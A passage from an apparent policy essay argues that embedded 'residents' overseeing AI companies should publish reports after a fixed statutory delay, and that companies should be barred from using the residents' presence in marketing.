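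People are more likely to take a resident's silence as approval than that of a company's safety team or a yearly auditor, because they know how much a resident can see. If residents published nothing, the company would benefit from their reputation even while it ignored their findings. Safety teams and auditors can give false assurance too, and removing all of these overseers wouldn't make a model safer.

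Residents should publish regular reports on what they examined, what they asked for and didn't receive, and which problems the company hadn't fixed. Each report should come out after a delay, to give the company time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. The delay would have to be short, because AI companies replace their models quickly. Ninety days might be reasonable, with a longer delay for details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon.

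The statute should fix the delay, so that neither the company nor the White House could extend it to avoid embarrassment. Unless the law required residents to publish, the administration could silence them as it did the government's AI testing centre. Congress could also forbid companies from citing the residents' presence in advertisements or share offerings. Banks can't use a good examination rating to attract depositors, because the rating is confidential.
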